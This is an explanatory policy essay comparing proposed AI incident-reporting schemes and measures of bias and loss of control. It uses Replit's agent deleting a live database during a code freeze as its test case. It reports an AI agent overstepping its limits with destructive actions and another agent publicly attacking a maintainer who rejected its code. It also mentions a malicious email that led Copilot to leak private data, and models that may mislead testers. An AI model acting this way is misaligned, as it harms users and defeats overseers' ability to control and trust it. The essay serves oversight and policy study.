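In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. The incident is a useful test because it could reasonably be labelled either a "malfunction" or a "loss of control". The record below takes its confidence marks (known, estimated or unknown) from a template by Sidhu and colleagues, and its autonomy level from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which classifies the agent as semi-autonomous. The agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a coding task that its user had delegated.

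| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did it fail at its task? | Yes, it did not follow instructions | Known |
| Did it exceed its operator's limits? | Yes, it changed a live database during a freeze | Known |
| Did it treat a group worse? | No sign of this | Estimated |
| Harm | Temporary loss of data | Known |
| Severity | Low | Estimated |
| Stage | Released product | Known |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous | Estimated |
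| Technical cause | Not established | Unknown |

Both "yes" answers rely partly on Lemkin's own account. Officials searching for either malfunctions or losses of control would find this record without having to settle which label is right. If a lock had blocked the deletion, the harm would change to "none" and most of the record could stay the same, so the form would also work for near misses.

### What the proposed forms include

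None of the main proposals has all three of the yes-or-no questions at the top of that record. The OECD's form has the most official backing. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible items from four existing schemes and kept 29. Only seven are compulsory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
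- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

Reporters can tick several links between the system and the incident, so the Uber crash in Tempe could count as both a direct result of the software and a human error. Bias would go under harm to "human or fundamental rights". The form has no box for a system that exceeded its limits, and the field for autonomy is optional. The date, the system's name and its developer are also optional, so a valid report need not identify the product. The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", which mixes how bad the harm was with whether any harm occurred.

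*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for Georgetown's CSET, came closer to having a field for bias. It lists seven factors relevant to severity, including "distribution of harm", which records whether an individual, group or population suffered disproportionately. Another is whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out. Amazon's applicants could do neither if they did not know that software was scoring them.

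Sidhu and colleagues' 2026 template has a box for "discrimination/bias". It also counts affected non-users separately from users, which suits hiring software, where the user is the employer rather than the applicant. Initial, follow-up and final reports share an identification number, so a cause can change from "unknown" to "known" as investigators learn more. But a loss of control would appear only in free text, which is harder to count. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found neither severity nor cause among the basic fields of the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC. Their more specialised form, in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, adds both.

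Only Kumar and colleagues have filled in their fields for hundreds of events. They gathered 602 candidates, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Separate fields distinguish real losses from mere demonstrations, which a single "incident" label would have counted alike. Somebody suffered a real consequence in 38% of all records, but in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker and only 2 of the 199 responsibly disclosed weaknesses.

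The registry leaves out audits of biased output and conventional software that screens or ranks people, so it would not include Amazon's tool. Many of its fields are also empty. Public sources did not establish the agent's level of tool access for any of the 487 records, and 390 of them had no information on how well safeguards worked. Kumar and colleagues' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

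Developers' logs could fill many of those gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) looks for causes in the system's design, its surroundings and four steps of its operation: observation, understanding, decision-making and action. In the Replit case, if the agent's inputs never included the freeze, the cause lay in its surroundings. If they included the freeze but the agent overlooked it, the failure occurred at observation. If its reasoning log mentioned the freeze and the agent deleted the database anyway, the failure occurred at decision-making, and officials would have more reason to worry about other agents built on the same model. Ezell and colleagues warn that reasoning logs do not always reflect the reasoning that produced an action.

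They applied the framework to one case, a flaw that let attackers use a malicious email to extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot. They found that public information was not enough to establish why the agent had complied.

### From reports to trends

Even complete reports wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because people are also using more of it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a precise question. Its SORT format specifies the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For hiring software, an analyst might ask how many women a screening tool rejects because of their sex each year, out of all the women it assesses.

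The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two periods and compares the harm per unit of exposure. If harm doubles while exposure triples, harm per unit of exposure falls by a third, and Mengesha and colleagues would call the trend "mitigating". If harm per unit of exposure rises and exposure is not falling, the trend is "escalating". If the top of an estimate's plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst should not classify the trend.

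The worked case concerns chatbots that encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. The AI Incident Database had two full matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. But the estimated number of harmful cases behind those records rose at least 5,000-fold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because three of the 2025 records each described many users.

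| Proposal | Bias | Loss of control | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and colleagues | Human rights box | No box; optional autonomy field | Testing planned through the OECD's monitor |
| Dixon and Frase | Distribution of harm | No box | No trial reported |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Its own box | Free text | No trial reported |
| Ezell and colleagues | Possible, but not the focus | Analysis of logs | One case study |
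| Kumar and colleagues | Mostly excluded | Who acted, and how autonomously | 487 records |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Any question with a countable harm | The same | A worked case on self-harm |

It is still unclear whether two people would fill in any of these forms the same way. In the registry, a second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues do not report a rate of agreement. No such figure appears to exist for the other proposals. This uncertainty matters most when recording autonomy and whether an agent exceeded its limits, since both take more judgement than recording a death.

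### Which events should companies report?

California officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the legal threshold, so a better form would not have forced OpenAI to report it to the state. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. Kara also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, which might have helped Hugging Face, since it went days without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

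The definition of "near miss" needs a limit, or companies will have to report every risky product. Dixon and Frase would require companies to report near misses, such as a driverless car running a stop sign at an empty junction. They define hazards more narrowly than the OECD does, as unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event, and would make reporting them voluntary.

Arnold and Llerena propose a different test, which is how much the information would change officials' or the public's understanding of the risk. Good candidates are unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. The Hugging Face break-in fits all of these. A company cannot easily predict what will surprise an official, so Arnold and Llerena want an agency that can write detailed reporting rules and remove types of event from them once people understand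 those events well.

The test suits a regulator who wants to learn about new dangers, but it would give bias a low priority. Officials may learn little about AI from the tenth biased hiring tool, yet that tool can harm as many applicants as the first.

Some incidents also concern other governments. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when a country should seek international coordination. Three kinds of event qualify immediately, even without confirmed harm: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its model. For other events, assessors consider factors such as severity, spread across borders and whether earlier incidents had the same cause.

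Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert to other countries and three needed no international response. One of the alerts concerned an agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. They classed this as a loss-of-control case, but it did not trigger immediate escalation. None of the ten incidents involved discrimination, so the trial provides little evidence of how the criteria would handle bias. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different conclusions.

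In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to laws such as New York's RAISE Act that use computing power to decide which models to cover. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never see what other people do with it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, and would judge risk by autonomy, tool use and the setting in which people use the system. Replit's agent would probably be covered under these criteria, and Amazon's modest models might be too if hiring counted as a risky setting.

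### Cost, volume and secrecy

Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty to report creates more work for companies and officials, especially if people must review each report by hand. If an agency received 10,000 reports a year and spent half an hour reading each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time. Investigating each one for 40 hours would take 400,000 hours, or well over 200 people. An agency could handle many short reports if it investigated only a few, which is close to Arnold and Llerena's view that a light reporting duty can cover a wide range of events.

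Some reports would have to come from people outside the company. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Yan and colleagues, who found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. CSET proposes a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries and also considered mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

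A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that has to report only what its risk assessments find has a reason to do fewer assessments if no law sets a minimum standard for them. They suggest letting companies submit anonymised, combined reports. Kara would test "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. Such protection could harm victims if it also kept the evidence out of court, as Representative Moran's bill would.

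Detailed logs may contain users' private conversations or a developer's trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues would let companies submit redacted logs and keep complete ones for investigators. Companies also need to store logs long enough for incidents to be detected. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The company took about two months to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Secrecy can also be excessive, and Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models.

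### Reports or audits for bias?

The hardest objection is that bias is often not an observable event. Suppose a hiring tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women. With 100 applicants of each sex, an unbiased tool would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in seven. With 1,000 of each, it would do so about three times in a million. A small employer may never have enough applicants to detect the difference, but the vendor could combine results from many employers.

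Gomez and colleagues add that a developer could not apply the EU's duty to report infringements of fundamental rights until somebody had worked out which signs of a breach to look for in its data. They also distinguish events from "standing conditions", which are continuing harms with no clear beginning or end. They recommend handling these as banks handle fraud, by measuring the normal level of losses and raising an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance.

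The method was intended for psychological harm and manipulation, but it could also work for hiring. A regulator could require regular audits and treat a bad result as a reportable event. For example, employers might have to report when women's selection rate falls below 80% of men's, which the EEOC already treats as a warning sign. The threshold should not be the usual level of bias, or a tool that had always discriminated would never trigger a report. Employers would also have to file the audits with the regulator, because New York City's experience suggests that few will publish them on their own websites.

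Audits can't replace incident reports for rare failures. If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without exceeding its limits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a million runs, that would mean about 3,000 losses of control. This calculation also assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, but Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers.
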